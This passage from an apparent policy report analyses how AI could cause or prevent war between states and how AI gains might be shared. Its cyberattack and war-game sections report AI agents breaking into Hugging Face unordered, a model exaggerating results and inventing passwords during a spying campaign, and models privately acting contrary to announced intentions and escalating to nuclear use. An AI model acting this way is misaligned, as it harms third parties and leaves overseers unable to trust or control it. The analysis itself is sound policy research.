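Both states would do better than by fighting if the rising state could make a binding promise. If it gave the declining state 100 this year and 39 a year afterwards, the declining state would have 100 + 0.9 × 390 = 451, slightly more than it would get from war. The rising state would keep 549, against 450 from war. But next year, keeping the promise would leave the rising state with 610, while war would bring it 0.9 × 1,000 − 50 = 850, and no court can make it keep the promise.

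Without a promise, peace survives only if the declining state's chance of winning falls no lower than about 0.44. That limit moves when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | What peace then requires |
|---|---|
| None | A chance of winning of at least 0.44 next year |
| The rising state concedes as much as it can credibly promise, as Powell allows | At least 0.34 |
| The stream grows tenfold from next year | At least 0.49 |
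| The chance falls evenly from 0.5 to 0.1 over seven years | Nothing more; peace holds |
| War costs each side more than 400 | Nothing more; peace holds |

Powell's general rule is that states in such cases fight when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount that war would waste. In the example, what the rising state can secure by war rises by 315, from 450 now to 765 next year (0.9 × 850), while the war would waste only 100.

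The seven-year row matters most for AI. The declining state loses just as much power in the end, but each year's loss is small enough for that year's concession to cover. A slow shift therefore gives both sides time to adjust, without forcing the weaker side to decide at once as a sudden shift would. This is why the doubling time of AI's abilities is relevant to peace, although it is a poor guide to how fast those abilities turn into military strength.

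The assumption that war settles things for good is doubtful. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this kind do not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless it destroys one side. An attack on data centres would probably set a country back only a few years, because the country could rebuild. In the example, if victory secured the stream for only three years before the rising state became dominant again, war would be worth about 122 and the declining state would keep the peace. If victory secured it for four years, war would be worth about 155 and the declining state would fight.

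### Promises, shared gains and abundance

Sharing AI's gains can prevent a war if the weaker state can count on receiving them. Hosted access (use of a model on its owner's computers, as by the clinic in Malawi) is unreliable because the owner can cut it off in a crisis, when the user most needs the model. A treaty helps if the stronger state would lose more by breaking it than it would gain.

Fearon suggests a more reliable method, in which the rising state gives away part of the source of its new strength. European powers called this compensation: a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. If a leader in AI helped its rival keep a 0.44 chance in the example, for instance by selling it chips, it would not need to promise anything. In this report's terms, that is power sharing, and it may keep the peace where benefit sharing fails.

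Such transfers are dangerous if they cause a shift in power instead of offsetting one. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A chip sale that helps a declining state keep up makes war less likely, but one that lets a rival leap ahead creates a shift that both should fear.

Rendall and colleagues cite a more hopeful argument from the engineer Eric Drexler, that AI will make everyone so rich that the size of each share hardly matters. In the tenfold row of the table, a larger prize made the declining state quicker to fight, which seems to contradict him. But in that example, the last unit of income is worth as much as the first, and few people value money that way.

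Drexler's case looks much better if every doubling of income is worth the same. Suppose a state can have a tenth of the stream for certain, or gamble on an even chance of getting all of it or 5 a year. When the stream is 100 a year, the sure tenth is 10. Winning would double that more than three times and losing would halve it once, so the state gambles. When the stream is 100,000 a year, the sure tenth is 10,000. Winning would still double that a little over three times, but losing would halve it about eleven times, so the state takes the tenth.

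However, the tenth has to be guaranteed. If the state's chance of winning will soon drop to 0.1, its rival could then push the state's share down to about 13 a year out of 100,000 before the state would prefer to fight. Fighting today is worth as much to the state as a certain 700 a year, so it would still attack now. A binding promise of 1% of the stream would prevent the war, and the rival would give up almost nothing. Abundance lets the rival give up relatively little to make such a promise, which makes the promise easier to believe, but a promise is still needed.

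The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in a forthcoming paper that AI cannot end scarcity. He has a point about states, which often fight over things that no machine can make more of. There is only one Taiwan, for example, and only one country can be the strongest. Cheap energy and food might ease a dispute over an oilfield or a river, but the rivalry between the United States and China is mostly about security and rank.

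### Nuclear weapons and preventive attack

In the last row of the table, a war that costs each side more than 400 is not worth fighting, even for a state that expects to get nothing after the first year. Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war, so as long as the United States and China can each retaliate after any attack, neither has much reason for a preventive war, however fast the other's AI improves.

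AI could change that if it made retaliation unreliable. It might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or direct a missile defence that lets nothing through. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon doubts this because the other side could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. His doubt seems sound for the coming years, since the attacker would have to build the necessary sensors and interceptors and find nearly every weapon at the same moment, while the defender needs only a few to survive. Rendall and colleagues accept that Fearon may be right but worry that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire.

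*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If they are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it, perhaps with a limited strike that they hoped would not lead to nuclear war. The United States could race safely only if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, never found out about the project, or thought that they could win. The argument is good against people who hold both assumptions, but much weaker against someone who expects AI to give a gradual advantage.

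States have attacked nuclear programmes before. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the targeted countries had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) but held back.

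In a 2010 article, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied such attacks, and plans for them, between 1941 and 2000. They found these more likely when the two states had already fought, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic. An American planner might think that China meets all three conditions, but unlike the targets in that study, China has nuclear weapons.

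The 1981 raid also achieved less than its planners hoped. In 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that it drove Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme with much more money and staff. A government that bombed a rival's data centres could expect the rival to respond similarly, by expanding its programme in secret and building its next data centres underground.

Rendall and colleagues list further reasons to doubt that anyone would fight a preventive war over AI. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. For now, a deliberate war to stop a rival's AI seems unlikely, and a smaller attack that escalates is a more realistic danger.

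### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by covertly spoiling a training run, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres. Because every government would expect this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position, and to keep it stable they want states to make clear which step would follow which provocation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

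In the worked example, the rising state's rival can use sabotage to keep its own chance of winning from falling, which is much less damaging than going to war. Sabotage also eases the commitment problem, because the rising state gains nothing by breaking an agreement to pursue a project that its rival will wreck. For this to work, the rival must notice the project in time, the sabotage must succeed, and the rising state must not respond with war.

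The hardest part of judging a shift in power may be noticing it in time. In a 2014 paper, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed that the threat of attack keeps the peace when rivals can see a state's arms programme. If a state can build in secret, its rivals may attack on suspicion and sometimes hit a country that is building nothing, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. AI is easier to hide than a uranium plant in one respect, because a satellite cannot see an advance in software.

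*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether sabotage would succeed. AI may improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage becomes infeasible, and large projects with state backing may become able to resist cyberattacks. That would leave only the threat of a missile strike, and the resulting peace would be dangerously unstable. If a rival doesn't believe that anyone would bomb a data centre in Texas, the threat won't deter it, but if the rival does believe it, any false alarm could start a war.

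Accidents add to the risk of war. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, though no government had ordered an attack. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could easily have taken it for American sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that attacks made with AI may be harder to trace, which could lead great powers to escalate.

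The threat of sabotage probably already makes both governments a little more careful. But it is a poor foundation for lasting peace, because it depends on data centres staying vulnerable, and their owners are working hard to protect them.

### Models of racing and pausing

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Both states would prefer that neither race, because of the danger of war and of losing control of the AI, and each races only if it expects the other to. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a way for the states to check on each other should be enough to stop the race.

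Fearon's article gives a reason to be wary of this diagnosis. He thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. The United States and China have talked about AI without agreeing to stop, which suggests at least one of them still hopes to win.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when a pause would be in a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state faster, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would be a catastrophe for both. The result depends on how much harm each state thinks that catastrophe would do, on a scale where the benefit of winning safely is 1. The table gives the level of harm above which a state prefers to pause, calculated from the paper's formulas.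 The two states are equally capable except in the last two rows.

| Assumptions | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner's advantage is 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice as much uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Unequal rivals: the leader, with a 73% chance of winning | 0.4 | 4.3 |
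| Unequal rivals: the follower | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Between 1.6 and 8.9 in the first row, it would be stable for both states to pause or for both to race, and the trust dilemma correctly describes that range. Below 1.6, neither state will pause, whatever the other does.

A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier, so a believable promise to share the gains would help even before anyone has won. When the rivals are unequal, it is the follower that needs persuading, since the leader would pause at a cost of 0.4 and the follower only at 2.8. The follower would be reluctant to accept an agreement that froze the leader's advantage.

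The model leaves out war and treats the race as a single decision. Nobody knows whether the risk of losing control is 15%. Roussel and colleagues argue from opinion polls, expert statements and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024 that governments now fear that risk more. More recent evidence is mixed at best. Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026 the Trump administration was still arguing that regulation would make America lose its lead.

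These critics of racing are also less independent of each other than they appear. Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI*, the moratorium model and the paper by Rendall and colleagues. Two of the moratorium model's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This doesn't refute their arguments, but the three papers should not count as separate opinions.

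### How AI could make war less likely

AI could help with both causes of war that Fearon identified. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could supply better information, help to monitor arms control, and correct errors of judgement that people make under stress. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a leader in a crisis took an enemy's stubbornness as evidence of military strength and lowered his estimate of his own chances of winning. An AI adviser that drew such inferences correctly, and that leaders trusted, might have told the Tsar in 1903 that Japan would not be easy to defeat.

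That help has limits. Japan hid its strength, and a state with a good military secret will still hide it from the other side's AI. Better information can also reveal that a rival really is about to pull ahead or, as Britain discovered about Germany, that it is bent on conquest. The AI could also be wrong. Rendall and colleagues note that military AI would inherit its designers' biases and that an adversary might manipulate it.

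Monitoring does more to make promises credible. If each side can see early that the other is breaking an agreement, it can respond before the balance of power has shifted far. A single large shift then becomes a series of small ones, which do not lead to war in the worked example. AI that reads satellite images and electricity records could speed up detection and response, provided both sides accept its findings.

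Some writers expect advanced AI to let states bind themselves, for instance by having a system that neither side can override carry out a treaty. That would remove the commitment problem. But nobody has shown how a government could be sure that its rival had no hidden way to change such a system, and a state would be rash to rely on one for its security today.

AI also makes some crises worse by speeding them up. Fearon compared two states that both gain by striking first to gunslingers who would rather live in peace but fear being shot in the back. By Powell's formula, if war destroys a tenth of what the states are fighting over, peace becomes unstable once striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Cyberweapons that work only until the victim repairs the flaw they exploit could give such an advantage. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage alone had ever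 caused a war, but he thought it could make other disputes harder to settle.

### Signs of rising danger

A government can watch for most of these dangers without knowing when superintelligence will arrive.

| Sign | Why it matters | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A state expects its rival to pull far ahead within a year or two | No concession can cover so sudden a loss | AI progress is fast, but Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in public that China is racing to superintelligence |
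| Governments hide their AI projects | Rivals may attack on suspicion | Secrecy and technology controls are weaker than in the nuclear arms race |
| The leader withdraws chips or access that it had offered | Its other promises lose value | The US has loosened some controls and allows conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China |
| Nuclear powers doubt that they could retaliate | War seems cheaper, and automatic launch becomes tempting | Several states have given assurances about human control, but not all may keep to them |
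| Data centres become safe from cyberattack | Only missiles remain as a threat | No public measure exists |

A single sign is weak evidence, since states also hide things and quarrel over trade in calm periods. The most dangerous combination is a sudden lead and growing secrecy, because the weaker side then expects a large loss and can't tell how soon it will come.

Taiwan combines several of these dangers. It makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so control of the island would affect the future balance of power. Powell shows that states find it hard to bargain over something that affects their future power when even a small concession would shift the balance sharply. A blockade of Taiwan would threaten the AI programmes of every country that buys its chips, and governments that had never planned to fight over AI might have only weeks to decide whether to do so.

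## Weighing what strong and weak states could destroy with AI

The harm a war over AI would do depends on what AI adds to each side's weapons. Strong states gain most from uses that save labour, because they already have the satellites, missiles and staff officers that those uses require. In other uses, AI replaces experts whom a poor state or a small group could never hire. In cyberattacks, AI both saves labour for strong states and provides expertise that weaker attackers lack.

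### Targeting at speed

The US military has used AI more in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Its main tool is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, picks out possible targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's Claude runs inside Maven, ranking the targets and drafting a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the war's 32nd day, the US government had counted 11,000, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026).

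Palantir's chief technology officer claims that planning about 1,000 targets for the Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person has now planned twice as many in two weeks. If that is accurate, the labour per target fell by a factor of at least 1,300. Palantir has a commercial interest in the claim, but even a much smaller saving would be large. The saving matters only to a state with thousands of bombs and missiles, though, because a country with twenty missiles can choose its targets by hand.

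Faster targeting can also mean more mistakes. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software may well have improved since.

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials who blamed human analysts rather than AI, which many people had suspected. The analysts had missed signs that part of a naval compound had become a school. Even if the officials are right, a system that produces hundreds of strike coordinates a day leaves people less time to catch an old mistake.

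The record is longer in Somalia, where an early version of Maven arrived in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), working with the monitoring group Airwars, compared the years before and after in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 in the two years before to 153 in the two years after, and the minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, since deaths per strike rose by only about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon still keeps secret how many strikes used it. The record doesn't support the claim that AI makes air strikes safer for civilians, but it can't show that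 AI made them more dangerous.

The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, says humans make every lethal decision. American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but US law sets few explicit limits on where AI may be used in conventional strikes.

### The search for hidden nuclear forces

How easily AI could undermine nuclear retaliation depends on how many weapons it has to find. If it finds each submarine or mobile launcher with probability *q*, independently of the others, it finds all *n* of them with probability *q*^*n*.

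| Weapons to find | Chance of finding all, if *q* is 90% | If *q* is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 submarine | 90% | 99% |
| 8 submarines | 43% | 92% |
| 100 mobile launchers | 0.003% | 37% |

Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine at sea, and often only one, so better methods of finding submarines would threaten small arsenals long before large ones. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that each submarine would be found independently of the others, because a single advance in sensors could expose a whole fleet at once.

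No public evidence shows that any state is close to this. Rendall and colleagues also cite the view that espionage would soon cancel any such lead. They worry more that a weaker nuclear power, afraid of losing its weapons, might let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if the leadership was dead.

### Language models in simulated crises

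An AI model can influence a war without controlling any weapon, because officers may act on its advice. In 2024, a team led by Juan-Pablo Rivera used war games to study what models would advise and found that most escalated, often suddenly and with no clear pattern. Another team, led by Max Lamparth, found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

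In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games in which each side could build a reputation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to back down only a quarter of the time.

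Payne's results differ from the earlier findings because the models often escalated deliberately, and their escalation depended on the situation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its games, so testing it only without time pressure would have made it look safe.

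The rules explain some of this aggression. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a random "accident" could make a move more extreme than the model had chosen. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents.

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, though threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

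Part of the difference comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games averaged about 31, counting both sides, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to it in 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31). The rest probably comes from rules that rewarded escalation and from opponents that also escalated. Neither study had people play the same scenarios, so neither shows whether the models are more dangerous than a human cabinet.

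A defence ministry should worry more about how unstable the answers are. When asked the same crisis question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although the difference may partly reflect real doctrine.

Other changes that should not matter also had an effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of a game, and some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, as Jensen and colleagues summarise it. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, while appeals to norms strongly reduced escalation. An official who wants a model to recommend force can probably get that answer by rewording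 the prompt.

### Drones and the weaker side

Ukraine has used cheap drones to hold off a much larger army. Its defence ministry says drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (The Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). In September, drones caused about 70% of the Russian losses that Ukraine recorded. These figures come only from Ukraine, whose units earn equipment for confirmed kills, though the ministry says it checks each kill on video. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026).

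AI accounts for only part of this. McAuliffe notes in *Lethal algorithms* that AI-guided drones appear to be a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used. Most still have a human pilot. When jamming cuts the pilot's link, AI running on a chip with a camera can keep the drone on course for a target that a person has already chosen. One Ukrainian package takes over for the last 500 metres.

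Russia has gone further with the V2U, which selects its own targets after launch. Versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator. In July 2026, another Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its software had chosen the final point of impact.

This kind of software is cheap to copy, but it does not always work well. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because most are camouflaged. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term. However, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

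A small group could use such drones to kill people in a crowd or shut an airport. But a country needs factories and a steady supply of parts to hold a front. Ukraine has both, along with foreign money. The technology therefore helps a weaker state like Ukraine defend itself more than it helps a very poor state.

### Cyberattack

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what frontier models can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. In April 2026, the model completed 22 steps on average and the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI reports that a newer version of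 the model then completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts, three successes could come from a true success rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%. The simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the tests measure whether a model can do the work but not whether it would be caught.

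Evidence from real attacks is thinner. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points in each operation. A few break-ins succeeded. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented passwords, and Anthropic published little that outsiders could use to check its account. But the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 confirmed that AI agents can get into a real company's systems.

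If AI does 80% to 90% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. A large intelligence agency could go from spying on hundreds of organisations to thousands, and it has the analysts to use what it steals. A criminal group of five could do the work of 25 to 50 people, which would change its position more than the agency's.

Such groups may not have to wait long for the newest abilities. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyberattacks, and by July 2026 the gap was smaller. It is not yet clear whether open models will match the latest jump in ability as quickly.

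The damage from cyberattacks has so far been mostly economic. Russia released NotPetya against Ukraine in 2017, and it spread around the world, doing about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. An attack that shut down hospitals or the power grid in winter could kill people, but it would rarely destroy as much as bombing.

### Biological weapons

A biological weapon could kill more people than any number of drones, so even a small increase in the number of people able to make one would matter. The best public evidence on whether AI could cause such an increase is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could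 also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes, the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

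The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn beginners into virologists. It is much weaker evidence about newer models, or about a group that already includes a trained biologist and needs help with only one or two steps.

States have less to gain from biological weapons than small groups do, because an epidemic can spread back across the border and kill their own people. That risk would not deter a sect that wants the world to end.

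### How attack and defence change as both sides improve

In a 2019 article, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that whether AI favours attack or defence can change as both sides put in more effort. Attack often gains at first, because the defender has too few resources to cover every gap. Once the defender can cover nearly all of them, further effort by both sides favours defence.

Software shows how this works. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*. If the defender repairs a share *r* of the flaws it finds, the attacker is left with

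100 × *p* × (1 − *rp*)

flaws that it can use.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws left to the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | If it repairs 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |

For a defender that repairs every flaw, AI is dangerous at first but eventually makes the system safer than before. A defender that repairs only 60% of flaws never reaches the safer stage. The first defender may resemble a large software company, and the second a provincial hospital with old equipment and no security staff. On this model, the same growth in AI would protect rich countries and expose poor ones. The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers constantly add, and it assumes that both sides get equally good AI at the same time.

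Defenders are already using these tools. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to look for faults in a test version of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

Land war may have followed a similar path. An attacker can find a gap when few soldiers hold a long front, but in Ukraine drones now watch and strike across a zone some 20 kilometres deep. Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults there. At current levels, drones seem to favour the defender, though a swarm that outnumbered the defender's interceptors could reverse that.

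Defence against disease improves more slowly. An attacker needs to succeed only once, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people. AI can speed up vaccine design but has much less effect on the later steps.

### Whether wide possession would deter

If AI helps weak states defend themselves, the world might be safer if every state had it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made that argument about nuclear weapons in *More May Be Better* (1981). He thought that a small nuclear force was enough to deter a large one, because no gain is worth losing a few cities, and that even reckless leaders could see this. He concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make states more cautious.

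Scott Sagan replied that the organisations that control nuclear weapons make mistakes. Military officers may favour preventive war, leave their forces open to attack, or hide accidents to protect their careers. A new nuclear state without firm civilian control would be especially prone to these failures. Waltz could point out that no nuclear power had ever used the bomb against another, but Sagan could cite the false alarms and near-accidents of the Cold War and question how long such luck would last.

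Statistical studies have not settled the dispute. In 2009, Robert Rauchhaus found that war was much less likely between two nuclear states than between two states without nuclear weapons, although smaller clashes were more likely. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged this in 2015, pointing out that earlier work implied that nuclear weapons made war between two nuclear states 2.7 million times less likely, which is hard to believe from so few cases. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found no significant difference in the likelihood of war, but they found more low-level conflict when only one of the two states was nuclear.

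Scholars also disagree about whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. In 2013, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no better than others at getting their way with threats, while Matthew Kroenig found that the state with the larger arsenal tended to win crises between nuclear powers. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and war between major powers is rare anyway, so a few events can change the results. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. That one conflict counts against the strongest form of Waltz's claim.

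Waltz's argument is weaker when applied to AI, even if he was right about nuclear weapons. Deterrence requires the attacker to know what it will suffer, but states keep their AI secret. A state that demonstrated a cyberweapon would show its rival which flaw to repair. Ukraine's drones have inflicted heavy losses on Russia, but they could not prevent the invasion, because nobody in Moscow foresaw those losses in 2022.

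Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. A missile's path shows where it came from, but a cyberattack may pass through computers in ten countries, and investigators may never trace an epidemic to a laboratory. A state that could not identify its attacker might do nothing or strike the wrong country.

The number of possible users matters most. Suppose that each holder of a catastrophic weapon has a 0.1% chance of using it in any year. With nine holders, the chance that at least one uses it in a given year is about 0.9%, but with 1,000 it is 63%. AI is not such a weapon today, and most people who download a model could not do great harm with it. But if a future open-weight model did make mass killing easy, deterrence between governments would not restrain the individuals who had it, because they do not have cities to lose, as the states Waltz wrote about do.

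Wide possession of defensive tools does not run into these difficulties, because a repaired flaw or a stock of vaccine protects its owner whoever the attacker is. How much such tools would help depends on the use:

| Use | Who gains most | Strength of evidence | Would sharing defensive tools help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster targeting | Strong states | Good on speed, poor on accuracy and civilian harm | A little, through shelters and air defence |
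| Finding hidden nuclear forces | Strong states, against small arsenals | Almost none in public | Yes, but states guard these methods closely |
| AI advice in a crisis | Nobody clearly | Simulations only, with conflicting results | Yes, if shared tests reveal unstable models |
| Cheap drones | Middling states on the defensive | Strong for drones, weak for AI guidance | Yes, though jammers and interceptors also help an attacker |
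| Cyberattack | Strong states in scale, small groups in skill | Good in tests, limited in real attacks | Yes, most of all where staff can make the repairs |
| Biological weapons | Small groups | One good trial, on models from 2025 | Yes, through early detection and vaccines |

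## Choosing what to share

Defensive tools are the easiest part of AI to share, but a country that wants faster growth, or more control over its own technology, will ask for more. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what a leading state or company could share into three categories: resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and money.

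Some people support sharing because they want growth in poorer countries. Others want self-determination, meaning that a country can develop and regulate technology to suit its own needs. Leading states often want something in return, such as allies or calmer competition.

| What the giver shares | Main cost to the giver | What the receiver needs first | Can the giver take it back? | Aim it serves best |
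|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing credits | Use of scarce chips | Engineers, data, internet | Yes, at once | Growth |
| Chips | The chips, and perhaps a new competitor | The same, plus steady power and a building | Hardly, once delivered | Self-determination |
| Training | Teachers and grants | Jobs that keep graduates at home | No | Self-determination |
| Hosted access to a model | Compute for every query | Internet and devices | Yes, at once | Growth |
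| Published weights | Lost sales and lost control | Compute and engineers | No | Self-determination |
| Money | The money | A trustworthy way to pay it out | Only future payments | Growth |

A gift that the giver can take back is safer for the giver, but it does less for the receiver's independence.

### Chips, data and skills

Developers in poor countries can get compute in two main ways. Several governments can buy chips together and divide the time on them, as European states share the particle accelerators at CERN. Or a government, charity or cloud company can pay part of a developer's bill for rented computers. Dennis and colleagues think such subsidies are more feasible than helping a country build a chip industry, which takes enormous capital and expertise. Packaging chips or running data centres would be a more realistic start.

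Because chips are scarce, a leading developer cannot use computing time that goes to a start-up in Accra. Transferring a very large amount of computing time could slow the most advanced AI work and delay discoveries that would have helped the recipients too. People who think AI is moving too fast would welcome the slowdown.

Compute is of little use without reliable power, engineers to run it and data to train models on. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw about 1.5 megawatts day and night, which a large city can supply more easily than a district with daily power cuts.

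Countries struggle to keep the engineers they train. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022. At that rate, if a donor pays to train 100 researchers, only 20 stay in the country it meant to help, and each of them costs the donor five times the price of the course. Some of those who leave will send money home or return later, but a training programme probably needs local research jobs as well.

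Data is relatively cheap to share. The Canadian company Cohere collected text in dozens of neglected languages for its Aya project and made it public. A country could also put its data in a trust, which would license it to developers in return for a share of their revenue. The trust would earn little, though, if developers could copy the same text from the web for free.

Sharing resources does more for self-determination than other gifts because the receiver learns to build things. It also carries more risk, since the same chips and skills can serve a weapons programme. A cloud company can reduce that risk by checking what kind of work its customers run and withdrawing credits from anyone who trains a dangerous model, but it cannot do this with chips in someone else's building.

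### Access to finished models

Most people will never train a model and have more to gain from using one, but price is often the obstacle. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average monthly income in a low-income country. A programmer's moderate use of an Anthropic model cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly GDP per head in Ethiopia.

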